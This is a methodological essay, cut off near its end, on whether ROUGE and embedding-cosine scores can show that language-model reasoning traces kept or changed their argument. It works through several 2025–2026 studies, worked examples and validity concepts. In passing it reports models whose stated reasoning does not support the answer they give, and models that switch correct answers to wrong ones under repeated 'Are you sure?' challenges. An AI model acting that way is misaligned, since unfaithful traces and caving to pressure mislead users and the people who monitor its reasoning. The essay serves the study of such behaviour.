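# Text-similarity metrics as evidence about model reasoning

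## What text similarity is asked to show about reasoning

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a large language model writes before or with its answer. Researchers read traces to see why a model reached a result, and they often need to compare two of them, such as traces from before and after a change to the prompt, or traces that one model writes for the same question in English and in Hindi. When there are thousands of pairs, too many to read, researchers usually rely on a text-similarity metric, a score that a program computes from the two texts alone and that rises as the texts become more alike. Some metrics, such as the ROUGE family, count shared words. Others, such as cosine similarity between embeddings, compare lists of numbers that a second model assigns to each text.

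Researchers tend to conclude from a high similarity score that the reasoning stayed the same, and from a low score that it changed. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, inferred from high scores that the reasoning had stayed the same in traces that ended in opposite answers. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, built the same inference into a content moderation tool. Five copies of one model, each with a different prompt (one stresses harm, another free expression), decide whether a post should stay up. If their justifications have a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.72 but fewer than four of the five agree on the decision, the tool classes them as "reasoning similarly but concluding differently" and marks the post as a candidate for human review. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, inferred from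 low scores between matched steps that the explanations users receive differ by language, even when both answers are correct.

### Wording, argument and computation

In these conclusions, "reasoning" can mean the wording of a trace, the argument in it, or the computation that produced the answer. An argument consists of claims, the support some of them give to others, and a conclusion, so two people can make the same argument without sharing a sentence. The computation happens inside the network as it generates text, and people reading the trace do not observe it directly.

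A trace's wording, its stated argument and the computation behind the answer can change separately. A paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the argument, while adding a single "not" can reverse the argument and leave nearly every word in place. The stated argument may also have little to do with the computation, so researchers speak of a trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked whether the village of Deir Huwayt lies south of Qabu Shamsiyah, and it answered correctly in eight of ten runs. With the two names swapped, it answered correctly in three of ten. In the seven failures, the reasoning was correct until the final "yes" or "no". The arguments in a failed trace and a successful one would therefore match almost to the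 end. It would be true that the stated argument stayed the same, but the text doesn't show what produced the wrong final word.

Several researchers who use similarity scores limit what they claim the scores show about reasoning. Sun and colleagues make claims only about the visible trace, not about hidden computation. Wawer and Chudziak say their measure captures text-level similarity and gives no direct access to latent reasoning. In *Disagreement as Data*, Tajik, Simon and colleagues (2026) compared the traces that paired agents produced while labelling transcripts of mathematics tutoring. They treat these traces as textual artifacts, not as evidence of authentic cognition.

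Such disclaimers address only part of the problem. A similarity metric takes only two pieces of text as input, so it most directly measures how alike their wording is or, if it uses embeddings, how alike they are in whatever features the embedding model learned to encode. A claim about the argument requires an inference from that measurement, and a claim about the model's computation requires a second inference, which depends on the trace being faithful. A researcher who makes no claim about computation still has to justify the first inference.

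### How the scores work

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. The simplest member of the family, ROUGE-1, counts single words. *StatLLM* (2025), a dataset for evaluating the statistical code that language models write, sets out the calculation in full. Take two texts X and Y, with |X| and |Y| words. For every distinct word, take the smaller of its two counts, and add these up:

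$$m = \sum_{w} \min\big(\text{count}_X(w),\ \text{count}_Y(w)\big)$$

If X is the reference, recall is m/|X|, the share of the reference that the other text covers, and precision is m/|Y|, the share of the other text that the reference covers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and it simplifies:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2m}{|X| + |Y|}$$

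Because the first formula takes the minimum of the two counts, a text gets no extra credit for using a word more often than the other text does. If one text uses "source" ten times and the other uses it twice, only two uses count. The short form of F1 shows that the score is the same whichever text serves as the reference. This is convenient for comparing reasoning traces, since neither trace is a model answer for the other.

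ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of adjacent words, so it is more sensitive to local order. ROUGE-L replaces m with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. All of these metrics measure surface overlap. The survey *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) points out that surface overlap can penalize a valid paraphrase.

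Embeddings are meant to cure that fault. An encoder, itself a trained model, turns a text into a list of numbers (the embedding), and after suitable training it gives similar lists to texts of similar meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. The toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. Doubling every number in one vector doesn't change the score, because it depends only on the vectors' directions.

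Much of the method's popularity comes from its speed. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) noted in *Sentence-BERT* that the earlier language model BERT had to process both sentences of a pair together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours. Their modified network embeds each sentence once, and the embeddings are then compared by cosine similarity, which cuts the time to about five seconds. But Tavakolian and colleagues observe that the cosine for the same two texts depends on the encoder, the network layer that supplies the numbers, how the software pools the numbers for separate words into a single list, and normalization.

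A researcher must also decide whether to compute one embedding for each complete trace (whole-trace similarity) or match the individual steps (step-level similarity). Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) included both kinds in *ROSCOE*, an early suite of scores for step-by-step reasoning, arguing that general text metrics compare two texts as a whole and were not designed to assess single steps. They wanted to grade one trace against the problem statement or a reference solution. Sun and colleagues adapted the idea to compare two traces when neither is the reference. They find the best match in one trace for each step in the other, average the results, do the same in the opposite direction, and combine the two averages as an F1.

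Encoders also limit the length of their input. The encoder that Sun and colleagues use for single steps accepts 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but their traces often exceed 1,000. In preliminary tests, the cosines of the cut-off traces were uninformative, so for whole traces they used an encoder that accepts about 8,000. Tajik and colleagues cut their traces at 512 tokens, which removes the end of any longer trace, where the conclusion usually appears.

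### A worked example

Suppose a model has to name a year. A document in the prompt gives 1930, but the model's training suggests 1932. Here are three invented traces.

- Trace A: "The source says 1930. I recall 1932. The source is reliable, so the answer is 1930."
- Trace B: "The source says 1930. I recall 1932. The source is not reliable, so the answer is 1932."
- Trace C: "My memory gives 1932, but I trust this document, which gives 1930."

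A and C both contain the argument that memory and the document conflict, that the document deserves more trust, and that the answer is therefore 1930. B contains the opposite judgement about the document and a different answer.

Ignoring case and punctuation, A has 16 words and B has 17, and they share 15. The unshared words are the second "1930" in A and the "not" and second "1932" in B. With A as the reference, recall is 15/16 and precision is 15/17, which gives an F1 of 30/33, or 0.91. The shared words appear in the same order in both, so ROUGE-L is also 0.91. A has 15 adjacent word pairs and B has 16, with 13 in common, so ROUGE-2 is 26/31, or 0.84.

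C has 12 words and shares only three with A: "I", "1930" and "1932". ROUGE-1 is therefore 6/28, or 0.21. At most two of those words occur in the same order in both traces, so ROUGE-L falls to 4/28, or 0.14. The two traces have no adjacent pair of words in common.

| Pair | Relation between the arguments | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | opposite | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
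| A and C | same | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| B and C | opposite | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The pair with opposite arguments scores far higher than the pair with the same argument. The last row shows a problem nearly as serious, since trace C has about the same ROUGE-1 score against the trace it agrees with as against the trace it contradicts. A further variant keeps A as it is, including the word "reliable", and changes only the final year to 1932. As in the Gemini failures, the argument stands but the answer no longer follows from it. This variant scores 0.94 on ROUGE-1 against the original A, while reversing a premise gives 0.91, so nobody could tell these two very different situations apart from the scores.

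Three short, invented traces cannot show how often real ones behave like this. They do show that two traces can score 0.91 while making contrary arguments, and 0.21 while making the same argument. This result may not hold for cosine similarity. A good encoder may well place A and C close together, but only a test can show whether it also moves B far enough away because of one "not" and one digit, and the answer may differ between encoders.

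### Validity

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, and they have developed terms for doing so. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these terms to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They distinguish a construct, the abstract thing of interest, from its operationalization, the procedure that yields a number. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one crude way to operationalize it. Here the construct is sameness of reasoning, and the operationalization is a ROUGE or cosine score. People tend to treat the construct and its operationalization as the same thing, and then don't notice when they differ.

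A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result when the construct has not changed. In a narrow sense, ROUGE is perfectly reliable, because the same two texts always get the same score. Validity, or how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, is harder to achieve. Jacobs and Wallach insist that validity is always a matter of degree. Two of the aspects of validity they describe are most relevant to reasoning traces.

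A valid score should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity). If careful readers judge that two traces give the same argument, the score should be high. Traces A and C show how ROUGE can fail this test. But the other measures must be sound too. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool in the US justice system that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending and uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Its scores would probably correlate with those of any other tool based on arrests, but the agreement would give a false sense of security because both tools would share the same flaw. Researchers have the same problem when they use a ROUGE score to confirm a cosine score. Both may be high because the two traces repeat the same names and dates and restate the same question.

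A valid score should also not vary with things unrelated to the construct (discriminant validity). Jacobs and Wallach cite models that US hospitals use to select patients for extra care. The models used the cost of past care as a proxy for need. But among patients with equal needs, those with poorer access to care had lower costs, so the measure partly tracked access, and with it race. Similarly, a score for reasoning traces might mostly track the topic, the length of the texts, or shared scaffolding, meaning text that most answers to a question contain regardless of method.

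A score may be useful for prediction even if it fails as a measure of reasoning. Wawer and Chudziak chose their threshold of 0.72 because it was best at identifying posts on which human annotators disagreed in a calibration set of 200. On 1,000 further posts, their classification correlated with human disagreement at 0.41, higher than any unsupervised alternative they tried. Jacobs and Wallach would call this predictive validity, which they note concerns a measurement's utility and not its meaning. The correlation is a good reason to send posts with predicted disagreement to a human reviewer, but it does not establish that agents above the threshold reasoned alike, because the threshold was not chosen using pairs whose arguments were known to match or differ.

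### Unrelated texts, repeated samples and positive controls

A similarity score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of pairs whose relation is already known. A claim about reasoning needs comparisons with at least three kinds of pairs: unrelated texts, repeated samples from the same prompt, and a positive control, which is a pair whose reasoning is known to differ. The scores of the first two are the baseline similarity.

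Unrelated texts are needed as a baseline because their similarity scores are rarely zero in practice. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, paired comments at random from two political forums on Reddit. The average cosine was 0.111 under the encoder mpnet, 0.520 under BGE and 0.924 under DeBERTa, which was not trained for sentence similarity. Wawer and Chudziak's threshold of 0.72 would be far above the average for random pairs under mpnet, the encoder they used, and far below it under DeBERTa. Tajik and colleagues' results need the same caution. Their agents' traces had a mean cosine of 0.957 when the agents chose the same label and 0.904 when they chose different ones. The gap is large relative to the spread of the scores, so the metric did carry information about agreement. But a reader who saw only the 0.904 would think the traces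 were nearly identical.

Sun and colleagues build the correction into their step-level score. For each pair of languages they estimate a floor, the mean cosine between sentences from traces on different questions, and a ceiling, a high percentile of the cosine between a sentence and its machine translation. They then rescale each raw cosine c:

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{c - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

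with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. For one of the models they studied, the floors ranged from 0.157 to 0.381 and the ceilings from 0.912 to 0.980. The adjustment is not small. With a ceiling of 0.95, a raw cosine of 0.60 becomes 0.56 over the lowest of those floors and 0.38 over the highest.

Repeated samples show how much traces vary when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually choose words with some randomness, so two runs of one prompt produce different traces. If such runs have an average similarity of 0.80, a score of 0.78 between the old prompt and a new one is little evidence of change. If they average 0.95, the same score may well indicate a change. This is roughly what psychologists call test-retest reliability, though a model may take a truly different route on its second run. Sun and colleagues came close to this comparison. They paraphrased each question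 in English and found that, on 272 of 337 questions, the two English traces matched better, step by step, than the English trace and its counterparts in other languages. That is fair evidence that the language of the question adds divergence beyond what rewording produces. They acknowledge that they did not resample an identical prompt, which would isolate the variation due to chance.

A finding that the reasoning changed depends heavily on repeated samples, because its main rival explanation is ordinary variation in wording. For a finding that the reasoning stayed the same, the main rival explanation is that the metric cannot detect the change. Neither baseline can rule this out. A metric sensitive only to topic would give low scores to unrelated texts and high scores to repeated samples. It would also give a high score to any two traces on the same question, including A and B, however different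 their reasoning. A researcher who checked only the baselines would therefore see the same pattern that unchanged reasoning would produce.

How strongly a high similarity score supports "same argument" depends on the ratio between two rates: how often pairs with the same argument score that high, and how often pairs with different arguments do. Suppose the first rate is 95 percent and a researcher starts from even odds. If 10 percent of pairs with different arguments also score that high, a high score raises the probability of "same argument" to about 90 percent. If 90 percent of them do, it raises the probability only to about 51 percent, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. Only a positive control, made up of pairs known to have different arguments, supplies the second rate. Without one, there is no way to determine how much weight a finding of no change deserves, however high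 the score or large the sample.

A suitable control pair has to differ in its argument but share the question, the format and as much vocabulary as possible, as A and B do. Traces on different questions also differ in topic, so they can't isolate a difference in reasoning. Researchers can make suitable pairs by editing traces, or they can have people label traces that models wrote on their own. Editing lets researchers know exactly what differs, though edited traces may not resemble natural ones. In 2022, Golovneva and colleagues planted missing steps and arithmetic errors in correct solutions to see whether their scores would drop. Sun and colleagues describe checks in which removing a step should lower their step-level score, while rewording or reordering steps should leave it roughly stable. They present these checks as a complement to validation on natural traces. Their list also includes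 splitting and merging steps, but no edit that reverses a claim, which is how A and B differ.

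## Observational studies that infer reasoning from similar traces

If a model reverses its answer to a question but writes nearly the same trace both times, the trace seems to have had little to do with the decision. Jeripity Venkata makes this argument from 71 flip pairs, each consisting of two traces by one model on one question that end in opposite answers. The study is observational because Jeripity Venkata varied the prompts and scored what the models wrote, but did not control which arguments the traces contained or label those arguments across the sample.

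### How the flip pairs arose

The 200 questions come from PopQA, a set of factual questions built from the database Wikidata. Half are about subjects with very many Wikipedia page views, and half are about obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer of the right type, such as a different real film director. The eight models were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each counted twice, with thinking mode on and with it off.

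Flip pairs compare two prompts. In one, the conversation contains the model's earlier answer, and the user then reports a source that contradicts it and asks the model to think step by step. The other shows the same false information but tells the model to answer from its own knowledge because the document may contain errors. Only the obscure questions appeared with both prompts, so every flip pair concerns an obscure subject. Jeripity Venkata excluded responses that matched neither the true answer nor the document's. These made up 22 to 51 percent of responses to obscure questions, depending on the model. Of the remaining pairs, 19.6 percent were flips. The pairs in which the model gave the same answer under both prompts served as the comparison group.

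Before scoring, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases that referred to the conversation ("you mentioned"), the document ("the document says") or the model's own knowledge ("based on my knowledge"). The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 then produced one embedding for each whole trace.

| Pairs by the same model | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Different questions (500 random pairs) | 0.140 |
| Same question, opposite answers (flip pairs) | 0.784 |
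| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |

Flip pairs were thus 96 percent as similar as same-answer pairs. The two means differed by 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is usually considered a small difference. With ROUGE-L, they differed by 0.45. Jeripity Venkata concludes that a trace mostly displays what the model knows about the subject, with a little justification added, and advises people who monitor models to watch the stated confidence and ignore the argument.

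The study has better controls than many. It includes unrelated texts, and its same-answer pairs cross the same two prompts as the flip pairs, so the change of prompt alone can't explain the gap between their scores. It also supports the practical conclusion that the whole-trace similarity of a single pair is a poor guide to whether the answer flipped, because the two distributions of scores overlap by 74 percent. This evidence is not enough to support the study's conclusion about reasoning.

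### How far should the score have fallen?

The figure of 96 percent treats a cosine of zero as the floor, although unrelated traces averaged 0.140. A general version of the calculation subtracts a reference score x from both means:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{0.784 - x}{0.817 - x}$$

With x = 0.140, the share is 0.644/0.677, or about 95 percent. The correction changes little because random pairs differ in subject. For a claim about arguments, x should come from a positive control, in which traces argue differently about the same question. If those traces have an average similarity of 0.40, flip pairs retain 92 percent of the argument-dependent similarity. If the average is 0.75, the share is 51 percent, and at 0.784 it is zero. The study has no positive control, so its data fit all three cases.

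The example that Jeripity Venkata prints to illustrate unchanged reasoning suggests that x could be high. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with thinking off, had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, whom the document called a politician. Both traces describe a Japanese amateur astronomer who discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and also taught guitar. Claude accepted the document's answer under the first prompt and rejected it under the second, and the stripped traces have a cosine of 0.916. Yet they differ at the step that decides the matter. In the first trace, Claude wrote that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who is a politician, which makes the document compatible with its memory. In the second, it wrote that the claim does not fit what it knows about Seki. That is a change in the argument, and a fairly clear one, in a pair that scores well above the average for same-answer pairs. (The pair is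 not typical, since only 23 of the 71 flip pairs reached 0.85.)

Jeripity Venkata also searched the traces of 2,263 responses that followed the document for any that had concluded the document was wrong, and confirmed only one. If the search missed few cases, the reasoning in nearly all these traces supported the final answer. The two traces of a flip pair would then usually reach opposite conclusions in the reasoning text as well as in the final answer. They may still share most of their premises and differ in how those premises are weighed, but that is a much weaker finding than identical reasoning.

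Researchers can check this more directly by extracting the conclusion from each trace. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, challenged models up to eight times in a row with remarks such as "Are you sure?", and a language model that saw only the trace recorded the trace's conclusion. When Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one on a set of general-knowledge questions, 50.7 percent of the traces still concluded in favour of the right answer (95 percent interval, 39 to 62). In one example, the trace concluded in favour of option C, but the model answered D. The remaining traces no longer supported the right answer. The traces before and after a flip could have a high cosine similarity in either case, but a monitor who reads the argument would catch only the flips where the trace no longer supports the right answer.

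*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) provides some evidence for Jeripity Venkata's side. It includes a check of cosine similarity on solutions to competition mathematics, with 64 solutions to each of 60 questions. A language model from a different family than the encoder judged whether two solutions took the same approach, and it agreed with the cosine ranking on 83.9 percent of pairs. Pairs it judged the same scored 0.436 higher on average than pairs it judged different. Next to that gap, a drop of 0.033 looks like no change of approach. But the check drew its pairs from the top and bottom thirds of the similarity scores, which widens the gap and excludes the hard cases in the middle. A different approach to a mathematics problem also replaces most of the text, while a flip pair like Seki's needs only one different judgement. The check does show that cosine similarity can detect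 large differences in method, and a similar check on flip pairs would have been feasible.

### The stripped phrases

There was a good reason to remove phrases such as "the document says". The two prompts invite different phrasing, which would lower the similarity of any pair across them, whatever the argument. But the models' task was to decide which source to trust, and these phrases identify the sources. Consider two invented lines:

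- "The document says Norway; based on my knowledge, Sweden."
- "Based on my knowledge, Norway; the document says Sweden."

With the phrases removed, both lines become "Norway; Sweden", and any metric would give the pair a perfect score. Real traces contain more context, so removing the phrases rarely erases every difference. Still, Jeripity Venkata describes the layer that justifies the decision as attribution language plus a confidence score, and the comparison removes much of that language before measuring similarity. Some of the stability may therefore come from removing the phrases. Scores for the unstripped traces would show how much, but the paper reports scores only for the stripped ones.

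Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that leftover boilerplate, such as list structures and stock hedges, may inflate the similarity. Shared boilerplate raises the similarity of flip pairs and same-answer pairs alike, which pushes the ratio between them towards 100 percent.

### ROUGE as confirmation

Jeripity Venkata cites the ROUGE-L result as evidence that the finding does not depend on one metric. But the result confirms only that flip pairs were less alike than same-answer pairs, with a somewhat larger difference by this measure (d = 0.45, p = 0.002). The paper gives no mean ROUGE-L scores, so readers cannot tell whether flip pairs retained 96 percent of the word overlap or, say, 80 percent.

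Even if both metrics had been equally high, the second would have added little, because embeddings are partly sensitive to shared words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested this sensitivity with groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but means something else. An encoder passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. Encoders trained for semantic similarity passed almost every time when the distractor named a different entity, but did much worse when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom. Rizwan and colleagues did not test MiniLM, and their encoders are much larger, so the size of the effect in the flip-pair study is unknown.

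The two traces in a flip pair name the same entity but differ in how the model relates the document to what it remembers. Such pairs resemble the harder kind of distractor, so their shared words may have raised the cosine similarity as well as the ROUGE score. The same could happen when one trace negates what the other says.

### Eight models, 71 pairs

GPT-4o was the one clear exception to the pattern. Its flip pairs scored 0.132 lower than its same-answer pairs (95 percent interval, 0.077 to 0.188). Jeripity Venkata read five of the flip pairs and found that the traces had changed in substance. Under the first prompt GPT-4o stated specific facts, such as a birthplace in Hattfjelldal, Norway, and under the second it wrote that it had no specific knowledge. So the cosine falls when one trace contains facts that the other lacks. These pairs don't show whether it also falls when both traces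 contain the same facts, weighted differently, as in the Seki pair.

| Model | Flip pairs | Difference from same-answer pairs | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.132 | −0.19 to −0.08 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | −0.061 | −0.19 to +0.08 |
| Gemini, thinking off | 10 | −0.057 | −0.11 to −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 | −0.036 | −0.11 to +0.03 |
| Gemini, thinking on | 13 | −0.031 | −0.10 to +0.03 |
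| Claude, thinking on | 7 | +0.026 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
| Claude, thinking off | 10 | +0.030 | −0.01 to +0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | +0.047 | −0.01 to +0.10 |

The overall gap of 0.033 is the average of the models' differences, weighted by each model's number of flip pairs. GPT-4o's 12 pairs account for about two thirds of it, and the other 59 pairs average a gap of 0.013, so the overall figure doesn't describe either GPT-4o or the other models very well.

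With 3 to 13 pairs per model, the intervals can exclude large effects but not small ones. The intervals for every other model except DeepSeek R1 exclude a drop as big as GPT-4o's, which is good evidence that GPT-4o behaves differently from most of the others. But the intervals for DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and both versions of Gemini include the overall gap of 0.033, so the data don't show that these models' traces are unaffected by the decision. For Gemini with thinking off, the interval excludes zero but a permutation test gives p = 0.121, which is an unsurprising disagreement with only ten pairs.

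A further comparison, between three models' internal thinking text and the reasoning that users see, uses equally small samples. Over the flip pairs, the mean cosine was 0.709 for the thinking texts and 0.787 for the visible traces (p = 0.033). Jeripity Venkata infers that the visible text smooths over differences in the internal process. The lower score is weak evidence for this, since thinking text may vary more from run to run whatever the decision. A better test is to compare flip pairs with same-answer pairs within the thinking text, where the score fell by 0.139 for Gemini over 13 pairs and rose by 0.009 for Claude over seven. The encoder's input limit also complicates the result. By default, the encoder ignores anything beyond 256 word pieces, according to its model card, which luciancap001 quotes in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512* on the model-sharing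 site Hugging Face. The visible traces averaged about 180 tokens and mostly fit, but long thinking texts would not.

### Low scores

The opposite inference, that different wording means different reasoning, also has counterexamples. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems and altered the problem text step by step, for example by replacing an ordinary noun with obscure jargon. They measured each written rationale's drift from the first one as one minus the cosine similarity. Replacing a descriptive function name with a neutral one moved the median drift to about 0.24. Yet more than half of the rationales that drifted by 0.30 or more came with code that still passed the original tests.

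Ismailov and Asanova conclude that the models were reusing the old algorithm while describing the task in new words. The tests don't fully establish this, because two different algorithms can pass the same tests. Some of the drift is probably ordinary variation, since the models ran with a fair amount of randomness (a temperature of 0.7). The study had no baseline of repeated samples from an unchanged prompt to measure that variation. Even so, a drift of 0.30 clearly did not mean that the program had stopped solving the original problem. The same caution applies to low similarity scores between languages, such as those Sun and colleagues report.

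Embeddings sometimes fail to group even traces that people consider similar. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a system of cooperating agents five times on each of nine questions, and human annotators confirmed that the five traces for each question were semantically similar. Given one trace, two recent encoders had to find the other four among the remaining 44. Their top ten results contained 13.3 and 22.2 percent of the matches. Ten random picks would contain 22.7 percent on average, so the encoders did no better than chance. One possible reason is that the traces shared so much scaffolding across questions that the question made little difference, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and with only 45 traces, a quirk of the set-up could also be responsible. In the flip-pair study, by contrast, traces for the same question scored far above unrelated ones, so a baseline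 similarity from one kind of trace evidently can't be applied to another.

### Similarity between agents

Tajik and colleagues compared traces from pairs of agents that both ran on DeepSeek-R1-32B but had prompts giving them different personalities, such as bold and empathetic. The labels for the tutoring dialogue included greeting, instruction and encouragement. The analysis covers 9,746 pairs of traces in four groups.

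| Labels | Traces | Pairs | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | close | 4,598 | 0.965 |
| Same | divergent | 2,193 | 0.916 |
| Different | close | 275 | 0.954 |
| Different | divergent | 2,680 | 0.863 |

Tajik and colleagues used similarity itself to divide the pairs into close and divergent, so the close groups were bound to have higher means. This is why, in the two middle rows, some agents who disagreed appear to have reasoned more alike than many who agreed. The counts are more informative, with close traces in 68 percent of pairs with the same label and 9 percent of pairs with different labels. Cohen's d between the same-label and different-label pairs was 1.16, more than three times the figure for flip pairs.

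So in this setting the score does follow the decision, but it may not measure the argument, since a trace that defends "encouragement" will use different words from one that defends "instruction". The choice of encoder makes this more likely. Tajik and colleagues averaged the outputs of BERT, a language model not trained to compare sentences. Reimers and Gurevych found that cosines computed this way had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings of similarity. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that BERT's cosines were more strongly tied to surface wording than human ratings were. Their correlation with edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one sentence into another, was −0.50, compared with −0.25 for human ratings.

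Tajik and colleagues also had people read some of the pairs that they had classed as having similar rationales, choosing pairs with different labels and cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. One reader tallied 22 cases. In nine, a trace contained a hedged reason for the label that the other agent had chosen. In 12, a trace contained a reason against that label, such as "This could be instruction, but wait it's the student speaking". The sample is small and the count is one reader's, but it is direct evidence that two traces can contain contrary arguments even when their cosine is above 0.95.

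Low scores were also ambiguous. Among pairs with the same label and cosine similarities between 0.55 and 0.78, the readers found some in which the agents had different reasons for the label. For example, one agent might call a remark guiding feedback because it confirmed an answer, and the other because it corrected one. In other pairs, the agents followed different procedures, with one working through every label in the codebook while the other went straight to the one that applied.

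Wawer and Chudziak build on this work, citing it as showing that trace similarity separates consensus from disagreement. However, their moderation tool depends on the exceptions, which are posts where agents give similar justifications but make different decisions. Tajik and colleagues' statistics do not validate that category, and their readers' findings are a reason not to accept it as it stands.

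The moderation results look different from the tutoring results. Similarity reached the threshold of 0.72 on 17 percent of the posts on which at least four of the five agents agreed (41 of 238), and on 17 percent of the others (127 of 762). Reaching the threshold was therefore almost unrelated to whether the agents agreed, but it was related to how much human annotators disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, mean human disagreement was 0.81 where the agents disagreed in similar words and 0.73 where they disagreed in dissimilar ones. Where the agents agreed, the figures were 0.59 and 0.34. Oddly, over all posts, *lower* similarity went with more human disagreement (a correlation of 0.38). Both results can hold only if the relation changes direction as similarity increases, which makes it harder to say what the score measures.

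In their theory, Wawer and Chudziak call similar justifications with different decisions the signature of irreducible value pluralism, but they discuss their experiments more carefully. One post in this category complained that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built. The agents prompted to focus on harm and on community norms wanted to remove it, and those prompted to focus on free expression and on the law wanted to keep it. Wawer and Chudziak accept that a conflict of values could explain this, but so could the lack of context about who "these people" are, and the justifications might be rationalizations written to fit the decision. When all five agents received the same prompt, the tool's advantage over a simpler similarity measure disappeared. Wawer and Chudziak therefore have good reason to claim only text-level similarity. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*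 (2026), which also compares moderation agents by trace similarity, is similarly cautious and treats a trace as an observable justification, not a formal proof.

### Similarity within one trace

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, compared the steps of a reasoning trace with its own conclusion. They split solutions to 60 competition mathematics questions into steps wherever the model wrote "Alternatively", and measured similarity with MiniLM. The first step was the most similar to the conclusion, and similarity declined from there. They took this as a sign that the first step might largely determine the result. However, a first step usually restates the problem and sets up the notation, and a conclusion summarizes the solution in the same terms, so the two would look alike even if the first step had no influence.

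Liao and colleagues tested their hypothesis by other means. They had the model answer from the first step alone, and found that the correctness of this early answer correlated with that of the final one (r = 0.60). They then took correct conclusions, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, and inserted the remaining text as a new first step. In one version they also replaced any remaining mention of the right number with a number that was off by 1 or 10. A small DeepSeek model was 94.8 percent accurate with the correct text and 28.5 percent accurate with the altered text, while Qwen3-8B was 71.4 and 37.0 percent accurate. This is strong evidence that an early error can mislead a model, but it doesn't validate the similarity score. The two versions differ only in a number, so they are presumably almost equally similar to the conclusion, yet they have very different effects on the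 answer.

Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tested whether similarity could distinguish good reasoning from bad. After each step of a mathematics solution, Guo computed the cosine similarity between the correct answer and all the text so far, including the question. Similarity generally rose as the solution went on, and the curves barely differed between solutions that ended in the right answer and those that did not. Even incorrect solutions became more similar to the right answer, perhaps because any mathematical working makes the text more like a mathematical expression. Guo also used a second model's word probabilities to calculate how uncertain that model was about the answer after each step. Unlike similarity, this uncertainty differed between the two groups, falling steadily in correct solutions and staying higher in incorrect ones,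 where it often did not fall at all.

Similar steps can also differ in their effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measures a step's importance by how much adding it raises the probability that the model will reach its original answer. It estimates this by restarting the model many times from just before and just after the step. In a long solution to a geometry problem, steps 220 and 305 are similar remarks in which the model checks itself. Step 305 raised the probability by 0.42, but step 220 had no comparable effect.

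### What observation can settle

Observational studies can show that a similarity score correlates with something else researchers recorded, such as matching labels, human disagreement or a correct answer, and they can do this for thousands of pairs with little effort. They also help researchers find pairs worth examining closely. They can't show that two similar traces contain the same argument unless someone has recorded the argument in each, and they can't show which part of a trace produced the answer, because that requires changing the trace.

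Researchers can often produce the missing record for the stated argument by having people read the traces. At about 180 tokens per trace, the 71 flip pairs total roughly 26,000 tokens, which would take a few hours to read. Two or three readers who saw the traces without the final answers could mark which pairs give different reasons. The similarity scores of those pairs would then provide a reference value for the 96 percent figure.

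## Mathematical limits of overlap and cosine scores

Readers could supply the record of arguments that the flip-pair study lacks. But neither more readers nor a larger sample could make a similarity score identify the computation behind a trace, because the score depends only on the two texts being compared. If two different computations produce the same text, they get the same score against any given comparison text.

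### One text, many computations

If g(c) is the trace that a computation c produces, a metric s gives two computations the score s(g(c₁), g(c₂)). When g(c₁) and g(c₂) are the same text, this is the score of a text compared with itself, however much c₁ and c₂ differ. This is true for any s, so a better encoder can't remove this limit. Different texts don't prove that the computations differ either, since random word choice can lead one procedure to produce two quite different traces.

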